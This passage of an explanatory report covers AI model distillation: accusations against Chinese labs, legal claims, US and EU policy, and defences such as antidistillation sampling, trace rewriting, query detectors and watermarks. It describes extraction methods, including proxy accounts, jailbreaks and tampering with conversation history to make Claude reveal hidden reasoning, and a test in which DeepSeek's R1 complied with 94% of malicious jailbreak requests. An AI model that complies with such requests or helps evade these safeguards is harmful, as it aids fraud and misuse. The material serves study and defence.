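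DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during peer review at the journal *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that reviewers' questions led the team to add details about the kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying V3 model had been trained on web pages containing other models' answers, as nearly every recent language model has been. The denial covers only R1 and came before most of the activity that Anthropic reported.

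Many critics in the West found the complaint hypocritical. According to Latent Space, a large share of the replies to Anthropic's February post said that labs which had trained on the internet were now complaining about copying. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. A judge had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, according to Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*. The same article lists pending suits by music publishers against Anthropic, by WikiHow against OpenAI and by academic publishers against Meta. American companies also copy one another. According to OpenAI's account in an Engadget article, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

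This weakens any argument that learning from someone else's text without permission is wrong in itself, because American developers defend their own training by arguing that it isn't. It has no bearing on whether the Chinese campaigns took place. The developers' stronger complaint is about the use of stolen credit cards and false identities, which would be fraud regardless of the law on training.

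### How much copying contributes

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT. Targeted tests showed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were not well represented in the training answers.

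That result no longer describes the best copies. The 2023 copies started from weak models and learned mainly from finished answers, while the 2025 copies started from strong models and learned from long reasoning traces. AIME problems have a single right answer, so imitating style could not have produced the gains on them. Those gains don't show that knowledge transfers as easily, because a thousand mathematical traces contain few facts about medicine or law.

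Large models can also learn to reason well without traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. V3 is about twenty times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model for which copying worked much better. Small models therefore seem to gain a great deal from a teacher, while large ones can learn by reinforcement learning instead if the developer can afford the computing.

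Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese companies differ widely. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development. The scale shows that the companies found the data worth having, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. Toner thought that the size of the contribution was unclear from public information and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Toner argued that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot produce a whole model, and that Chinese engineers are also inventive. A commentary on the legal website Just Security makes a more modest claim than the agencies, that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

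The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's report on V3 says that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so the company did not present it as the full cost. The answers would have cost little to buy. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February contained 2,000 tokens of output, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $4,500 in total, and a hundred times as many would have cost $450,000. The value of the answers lies in the research that the copier no longer has to do, which is far harder to price.

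According to a post collected by Backlist, Zhipu distilled Claude and GPT-5.5 for its GLM 5.2 model, but this only solved the cold-start problem, and the remaining gains came from reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on open language models, complains that the laboratories use "distillation", the name of a general technique, for the narrower practice of tricking an interface into revealing what it hides. He considers how much the copied data matter a separate debate. Both are opinions posted on social media, though the account of GLM 5.2 fits the published experiments well.

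Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures, model sizes or tests. A convincing study would train the same large model with and without the copied data, and only the accused companies can run that comparison on their own models.

US officials disagree about whether China could overtake American companies by distilling their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could never get ahead this way. Representative Pat Harrigan, who fears that it could, suggested in an interview for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that China could trail by six to twelve months at 5% to 10% of the cost, then spend the savings on overtaking American companies when their market falters. A model trained only to imitate another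 will usually remain behind it, so Bessent is right about distillation alone, but a company that uses distillation as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way.

### Whether copies keep the original's safeguards

Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled without permission, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that copies learn little, if any, of the original's safety training. Neither reports testing this. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports a separate White House claim that copiers can deliberately remove the protections.

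In experiments, copying has made some student models safer and others less safe. Copying with LoRD, the method of Liang and colleagues, halved the student's toxicity score when the attacker included safety prompts. Gudibande and colleagues also found that their copies of ChatGPT were less toxic than the models they started from. But Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on even harmless examples can make a safety-trained model refuse fewer dangerous requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they had been built on.

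These findings are compatible because they concern different safeguards. Refusals are part of a model's answers, so a student model can learn them, but only if the copier asks dangerous questions and keeps the replies. The filters that scan requests to Claude and the staff who ban accounts are not part of the answers, so a copier cannot reproduce them by querying the model. Anthropic adds that, in its own tests, copies gained dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects. If that holds up, filtering out sensitive topics would not be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

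A finished model's behaviour also depends on what its developer did after any copying. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that copying was the cause, because DeepSeek could have given any model stronger safety training whatever its origin. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so users can remove any safeguards it adds.

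### What an owner can claim in court

The simplest claim is breach of contract. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the campaigns as violations of their terms of service, because the copiers meant to build competing products. The terms bind whoever accepted them, which may be a shell company or an invented person. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from resellers, and a buyer of transcripts has made no agreement with Anthropic. American courts also sometimes refuse to let a contract forbid copying that copyright law allows. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected public posts, partly on that ground.

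Distillation raises the question of whether a model can be a trade secret when its owner sells its answers to the public. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and its value must come from others not knowing it and not being able to work it out easily by proper means. The law treats theft and misrepresentation as improper but expressly permits reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it functions. A model's parameters clearly qualify as secret, but a distiller obtains only the answers, which clearly do not qualify because the provider hands them over.

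*Compulife Software v. Newman* could help the owner of a copied model claim that its trade secrets were taken. Compulife let the public look up life-insurance quotes one at a time, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough of these public quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them. An AI company could argue the same about millions of its model's answers, and would have a stronger case for hidden reasoning traces. Toner suggests another argument, that a copier who recreates a competitor's training data may have acquired that data by improper means. The use of false identities would matter in any such case, since reverse engineering is a defence only when done without misrepresentation.

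Copyright gives a model's owner little help against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and a model's answer to a bare prompt normally has none. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in an answer to the customer. Distillation copies neither the model's parameters nor its software, so it would not infringe copyright in them even if a court recognised such a copyright. In the suit that authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not. A court that reasoned the same way about distillation would excuse the training and look at how the copier obtained the answers.

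The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer system without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on the answers has therefore probably broken a contract but not this law. Someone who logs in with a stolen key has no authorisation, and in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) an appeals court held that a company can also be liable if it keeps using a system after the owner has revoked its access, so bans and warnings have legal value even if the copier opens a new account.

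These distinctions would help an owner only against a defendant on whom a court can enforce its judgment. Toner cites the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding for taking confidential files from Google, the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. Ding worked in the United States, but a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou with few American assets can ignore a US judgment, which is why the US government has turned to trade restrictions and sanctions.

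### US policy since April 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) says the document describes industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Defense One notes that it names no company. The memorandum acknowledges that the distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities, though their makers can sell them more cheaply. As a memorandum, it creates no offence and imposes no penalty. Lawfare's commentators doubted that it would deter China's laboratories.

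A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives dated 15 April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would go further. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the government would assess foreign extraction attacks on closed American models, publish a list of the attackers, and be able to impose sanctions on them or put them on the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods and technology to a company on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a policy institute. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* places the vote on the day before the White House memorandum. IAPS also recommends using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

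A week later two House committees opened an investigation into Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In August Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act, which would penalise foreign adversaries for distillation, as Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reported.

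None of this had produced a penalty by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in the student journal article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to use the Entity List. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on China to the annual defence package, but those bills restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

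Adding a company to the Entity List might not stop much distillation. The United States listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both for other reasons, and Anthropic accuses both of distilling Claude since then. The list limits what a company can buy from American exporters, but a listed company could still reach a model through a proxy service, which needs only accounts that appear to belong to someone else. The threat of being listed would matter more to a company such as Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad.

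The hardest part of drafting a law is separating theft from ordinary research. Academics routinely train small models on the outputs of commercial ones, which Toner describes as largely accepted if they aren't building a competitor. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but wants targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement, also warns lawmakers against confusing normal development methods with misappropriation. Nvidia has a stake in this because it sells chips to the companies that build open models. Toner adds that some measures against distillation could make American products less competitive or draw effort away from stopping parameter theft and disloyal insiders.

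The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced in October, would direct the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would impose no penalties. Johnson notes that NIST would have to define distillation attacks before it could write the standards.

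## Defences against copying and their costs

The bank could stop its rival completely by closing the query interface, but then it could not sell fraud scores. Every other defence leaves the interface open and is meant to make copying more expensive or easier to prove. Most of these defences also make the service worse for honest customers.

### Returning less information

The cheapest defence is to round the scores. In the earlier example, the rival recovered a two-input classifier from three probabilities: 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. If the bank returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 instead, the log-odds are 0.49, 2.44 and −0.49. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights.

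| Probabilities returned | First weight | Second weight | Bias | Verdict flips at x₁ = (with x₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Two decimals | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 | −0.25 |
| One decimal | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 | −0.23 |

Rounding fraud scores to one decimal still leaves a rival with nearly the right decision boundary, and a few more queries would average out much of the remaining error. Rounding may hurt an honest shop more than the rival. Suppose a €5,000 payment has a 0.4% chance of being fraud. The expected loss is €20, which justifies a €10 check, but if the score is rounded to 0.00, the shop sees no reason to make one.

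If the bank returns only "fraud" or "genuine", the rival needs about twenty queries instead of three. However, the shops can no longer set their own thresholds or run the label-free drift checks that rely on a model's confidence, so this defence against copying makes drift harder for them to notice.

After Carlini and colleagues recovered an output layer from OpenAI's log-probabilities, OpenAI and Google restricted what their language-model interfaces return. This protects exact information about the parameters, but a model can still be distilled from its text outputs alone. Providers therefore also show users a summary in place of the reasoning trace.

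Replacing full traces with summaries protects a model less than it appears to. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained one small student on a teacher's full traces and another on material derived from its summaries and final answers. The second student did worse at first, but after both had gone through reinforcement learning, they scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. The students needed only examples good enough to get them started, because reinforcement learning then made them reliable.

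Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Their student models all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to a large company copying a frontier model's programming skills. Summaries still make a copier do extra work, and they keep users from seeing passwords and other secrets that a model may repeat in its reasoning.

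### Altering the answers

A provider can also return full answers that make poor training material. A language model usually picks each next word at random according to its probabilities, and several choices are often about equally good. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) favour the choices that would teach the copier's model least. The provider doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it estimates this with a small stand-in model, called the proxy.

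1. The provider makes a second version of the proxy and nudges its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. For every possible next word, the provider compares the word's log-probability under the damaged version with its log-probability under the original proxy. If the word is likelier under the damaged version, training on it would push a student towards the damage.
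3. The provider adds this difference to the teacher's own log-probability and picks the next word from the adjusted distribution:

adjusted probability ∝ p(word) · e^(λΔ)

p is the teacher's probability, Δ is the difference from step 2 divided by the size of the nudge, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second word's weight rises from 0.40 to 1.09, so its probability becomes 64%. A word that started at 0.1% would stay below 0.3% with λΔ also at 1, so the text remains plausible.

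Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with simply making the teacher's word choices more random, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. To push the student below the accuracy it had before any copying, the random method had to cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%, while antidistillation sampling cut it only to 70%. Paying customers would still be unlikely to welcome 70% accuracy to protect the provider's trade secrets.

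Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether the damage to the students lasts. They ran the method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Immediately after distillation, the students performed worse than a student trained on unaltered traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up, and they beat a model that had received reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. The researchers consider even the 10% loss too much for a commercial service.

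Accuracy also understates how much a defence can hurt usability. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher model can stay accurate while its reasoning becomes unnatural and hard to use, so a fair test has to cover fluency too.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher unchanged and use a second language model to rewrite each trace before the user sees it. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriter, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and kept the instructions that harmed the students most. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems, a drop of up to 61.3% compared with students trained on the originals. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one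 set and 22% on the other, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

A frontier provider is unlikely to get that bonus. The rewriter had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion, whereas a company defending its best model has no stronger model to correct it with. Rewriting also requires generating every trace twice. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues scored the teacher mainly on its final answers, so their results do not show whether a user could still follow the reasoning. They also did not train their students with reinforcement learning, the step that undid antidistillation sampling.

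*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a gentler form of rewriting that keeps the information in the trace, as judged by human readers and similarity measures. The method lowered the performance of student models with up to 32 billion parameters, but according to Ma, Yeoh and colleagues its effect on students is limited.

### Checking who is asking

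Identity checks and rate limits restrict who can query a model and how often, without changing its answers. How much a rate limit helps depends on how many queries the copier needs. A daily cap will not protect the bank's classifier if three queries are enough to copy it. One attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed 1.2 million queries, which would take more than three years from a single account limited to 1,000 a day.

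Copiers of language models use thousands of accounts, which limits what a daily cap on each account can do. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent 151 million exchanges in three months, and Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that they came through just over 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 470 a day for each account, so a cap of 100 would have cut the traffic by almost four-fifths unless the company opened more accounts. It would also have blocked many honest businesses whose software sends hundreds of requests a day. The relay of almost 300,000 customer requests that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot used 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six requests a day for each account, which is too few for any practical cap to affect.

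Providers also look for accounts that share a payment method, device or network address, though a determined copier can hide those links. Toner told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Stricter identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but they also slow down students and small firms, and they don't stop a reseller with valid identity documents from passing on the model's answers.

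The remaining evidence of copying is in the queries. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance between each new query and the same account's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but tend not to for algorithm-generated queries meant to explore a model. PRADA was designed for classifiers, and a copier who sends a language model well-formed questions does not produce this departure from the curve.

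Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a window of 1,500 queries at once, whoever sent them. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions get similar lists. The score for a window is

(average similarity within old harmless traffic) + (average similarity within the new window) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

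If the new queries are like the old ones, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25, the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and the score is 0.30. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing batches of harmless traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table shows the share of windows each detector flagged, averaged over fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic.

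| Detector | No attack queries (false positives) | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | Only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Guo and Dong | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of unusualness | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted to text | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

A provider that receives ten million requests a day would have about 6,700 windows of roughly 1,500 requests to check. The new detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day and PRADA nearly 500. If attack queries made up 5% of the traffic in each of ten windows, the new detector would flag about six of those windows, and staff would have to find them among about 26 alarms. Much of the harmless traffic in the test came from narrow collections such as film reviews and news articles. A real provider's traffic is more varied, which should make an attack harder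 to detect.

### Finding accounts that work together

A single request in a copying campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Khilar built a monitor for this situation and tested it on real chatbot conversations, treating each network address as an account. Every week the monitor summarises each account's topics, compares them with those of the previous four weeks, and finds the group of accounts whose questions have moved in the same direction. It raises an alarm if that group stands out more than the top group did in nearly all past weeks. After settling the design, Khilar ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, with 50 simulated copying accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions a week.

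Three versions of the monitor caught campaigns built from a mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none. When the campaigns looked more like ordinary traffic, two of the three versions missed them all and the third caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test. But the campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did.

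The monitor detects coordination, which is not the same as copying. When ten accounts ran through a public mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might, the three versions raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose harmless customers behave exactly like a campaign in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts a false alarm in a share α of weeks. Any rule that catches the campaign with probability d also flags the harmless group with probability d, which causes false alarms in at least π · d of all weeks. So

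d ≤ α / π

If a group of legitimate users whose queries are indistinguishable from those of a copying campaign appears in 5% of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most one week in five. A company that copies a model by relaying its own customers' questions may be almost this hard to detect, because real users wrote the questions.

The copying accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, far more than at a large provider. When they made up 2.5% or less, no version of the method both kept false alarms rare and caught the campaigns reliably. The method looks more useful for extending an investigation. In a test where the monitor was given 30% of the copying accounts and the size of the campaign, it found 96% to 100% of the total.

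Khilar also tried an active test, which slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen periods and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulation, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. It also raised an alarm for 82% to 98% of harmless teams that had backup accounts, after slowing them down.

### Recognising a copy afterwards

If prevention fails, an owner may still want to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. The bank could compare the two models' mistakes. Suppose its classifier and the rival's are tested on the same 400 frauds and each misses 100. If the misses were unrelated, about 25 would coincide, so an overlap of 90 looks suspicious. But all models miss certain frauds, so the bank would need independently built classifiers to learn how much overlap is normal. Even if the rival's overlap exceeded that of 19 such classifiers, an independently built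 rival would have a 1 in 20 chance of the same result, which is weak support for a lawsuit.

A watermark gives stronger evidence because the owner plants it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had their rewriter insert a secret association between a trigger and a target into 10% of a teacher's traces. A student trained on those traces learns the association, so the owner can later ask a suspect model questions containing the trigger and check whether the target appears. The researchers compared this watermark with four earlier ones by asking a student with 8 billion parameters 20 questions, and repeated the test 100 times.

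| Watermark | Copies detected | False alarms on the same model before copying | Teacher's accuracy (88.8% without a watermark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 100% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Hidden signal in word probabilities (GINSEW) | 6% | 16% | 69.0% |
| Bias towards a secret set of words (KGW) | 0% | 0% | 71.2% |
| Message inserted into the text (VIA) | 100% | 2% | 88.8% |
| Trigger and target, by rewriting | 100% | 2% | 91.0% |

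Synonym replacement detects every copy only because it flags every model as a copy. KGW raised no false alarms here but detected no copies, although its detection rate was 88% on another student. With five questions, the trigger method had a 100% detection rate and no false alarms, but its detection rate was only 55% on a student with 3 billion parameters. The watermark remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, each of which made the student worse at mathematics.

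The false-alarm rates show little about how often unrelated models would fail the test, because the 100 repetitions varied the questions but not the innocent model. If the true rate were 2%, an owner who tested 50 innocent models would wrongly accuse one on average. A model could also pick up the association from web pages that quote the teacher's answers. The watermark would then show where some of the text came from, but not that anyone broke a contract to get it. A copier who uses the method of Liang and colleagues may also transfer less of the watermark.

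### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how well its defences work. Most of them protect Claude's reasoning traces. Software that holds a long conversation with Claude receives each trace in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message, so customers store reasoning they cannot read. Copiers had found they could make Claude reveal this reasoning by altering the earlier conversation.

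Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the first change. The interface now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed since Claude produced the trace. This check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On several models, only the account that produced a trace, or one linked to it, can use the trace. This restriction also protects privacy when somebody shares or leaks a conversation.

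Honest developers have to adapt, because many programs shorten old messages to save money or change the available tools halfway through a task, and both now cause errors on the affected models. Anthropic offers replacements for these techniques. A developer can also let the interface discard the trace, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

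The second measure is a two-stage classifier that blocks requests which try to extract the reasoning. The reports don't give each stage's error rate, but a second stage can reduce false positives. For example, if the first stage wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.08%. But the classifier blocks an extraction attempt only if both stages flag it, so two stages that each catch 95% of attempts catch only about 90% together.

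The third measure is punishment. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also limits the usage of persistent offenders, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

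Anthropic says that copiers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens and that its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. It gave up revenue to achieve this, turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But the figure can include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises on its own platform. KultureGeek notes that copiers may have moved to other providers, and that Anthropic has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. The measures also took effect within weeks of each other, so it is unclear from the overall fall which of them worked.

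A 90% fall in tokens may not reduce what a copier learns by 90%. A campaign that used to collect a million traces would still get 10,000 to 100,000, and Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled an open model's score on a mathematics contest with only 1,000. The 90% figure also leaves out final answers, which copiers can still use for training or for grading another model's work.

### What false positives cost

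At the hypothetical volume of ten million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic gives 0.1% as an upper limit, so the actual number at that volume would be lower.

As a defence deters copiers, harmless requests make up a larger share of those it blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of extraction attempts and also blocks 10,000 harmless requests a day. If copiers make 100,000 attempts a day, it blocks 90,000 of them, and one blocked request in ten is a mistake. If most copiers give up and only 10,000 attempts remain, it blocks 9,000, and more than half of blocked requests are mistakes. A provider that charges for blocked requests would then be charging mostly for harmless ones.

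Wrongful blocks disrupt long automated tasks most. If an AI agent makes 1,000 requests to finish a job and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 63%. Software can often retry or rephrase a blocked request, but a program that retries several times may start to look like a persistent copier. In practice the errors will not be independent, and they probably fall mainly on customers whose work resembles extraction, such as a teacher who asks for every step of a solution or a company that uses Claude to grade another model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum says that each common method of copying also has harmless uses.

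### Why no defence can be complete

Javaheri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dual use. A mathematician may ask a model for a complete proof to check it, and a copier may ask for the same proof to train on it. If the provider leaves out steps, both receive a worse answer. Customers can then switch to a competitor that provides complete proofs, so a provider that protects its model too strictly may lose more business than it would have lost to copying.

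The trade-off is easier to accept for narrow, dangerous subjects. Few customers need a model's help with advanced hacking, so refusing such requests affects few of them, and Zhipu reportedly abandoned an attempt to copy one Claude model because of these safeguards. Most customers pay for general skills such as programming and clear explanation, so a provider cannot withhold them. Javaheri and colleagues therefore put more hope in defences that examine many related requests together, although they know of none that works in real time.

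The bank has the same problem with its fraud scores. A shop that checks 50,000 payments for legitimate reasons collects the same inputs and scores that the rival wanted, and after that the bank has to rely on its contract with the shop.

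## What laws and standards now require

Most of the monitoring, repairs and defences described so far are optional for owners, but lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to require some of them. As of December 2026, the most specific texts are drafts or voluntary, and the main duties in the broadest law, the EU's AI Act, do not yet apply.

### The EU AI Act on accuracy and security

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system in their work. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

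The Act classifies AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, even though those are the systems adversaries try to defeat. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually does.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on model drift. Providers must also declare the accuracy level and relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act does not list those metrics or limit how far the declared figures may fall.

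Much depends on which metrics the provider declares. In the earlier infection example, accuracy rose slightly while precision fell sharply. A provider that had declared only accuracy could report a small improvement, and a regulator would have to argue that precision was relevant too.

The EU AI Act does not mention distribution shift, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats it as a matter of robustness, giving the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine changes how the images look. That reading fits Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment, though it is hard for a regulator to test whether a system meets that standard.

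Article 15 is firmer about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce these as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. The lender in the earlier example, whose interest rates pushed more of group A into default, used a fixed model, so the duty would not cover it unless regulators counted regular retraining as continued learning.

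High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but someone who copies a credit model by buying scores alters none of these. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control certain attacks, including "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define that term, so standards will largely determine whether it covers model extraction. A provider that breaches Article 15 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

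Other articles of the Act cover the language models in the distillation dispute. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. In discussing this requirement, the Act's preamble mentions model theft alongside leaks and unauthorised releases, so lawmakers were probably thinking more of stolen parameters than of copied answers.

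### Monitoring after a system is in use

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a post-market monitoring system. This system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include accuracy under Article 15, so the two articles together oblige providers to look for drift. According to Recital 155, the purpose of monitoring is to improve AI systems and correct them promptly.

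Article 72 lets the provider choose how to monitor its system. It sets no interval, sample size or alarm threshold, and it does not require the provider to obtain ground-truth labels. A provider could monitor only the population stability index, even though that index can miss harmful shifts.

A model's provider often doesn't have the labels. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, for example, the bank learns who repaid. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and another article obliges deployers to inform the provider where relevant, but neither clearly requires a bank to hand over repayment records.

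Providers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that kept them for only six months would delete its predictions half a year before it learned which customers had defaulted.

Providers must report serious incidents, in which a malfunction leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They do not have to report drift itself. The slow decline of a sepsis model would count as a serious incident only once someone could connect it to harmed patients.

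### The delay of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
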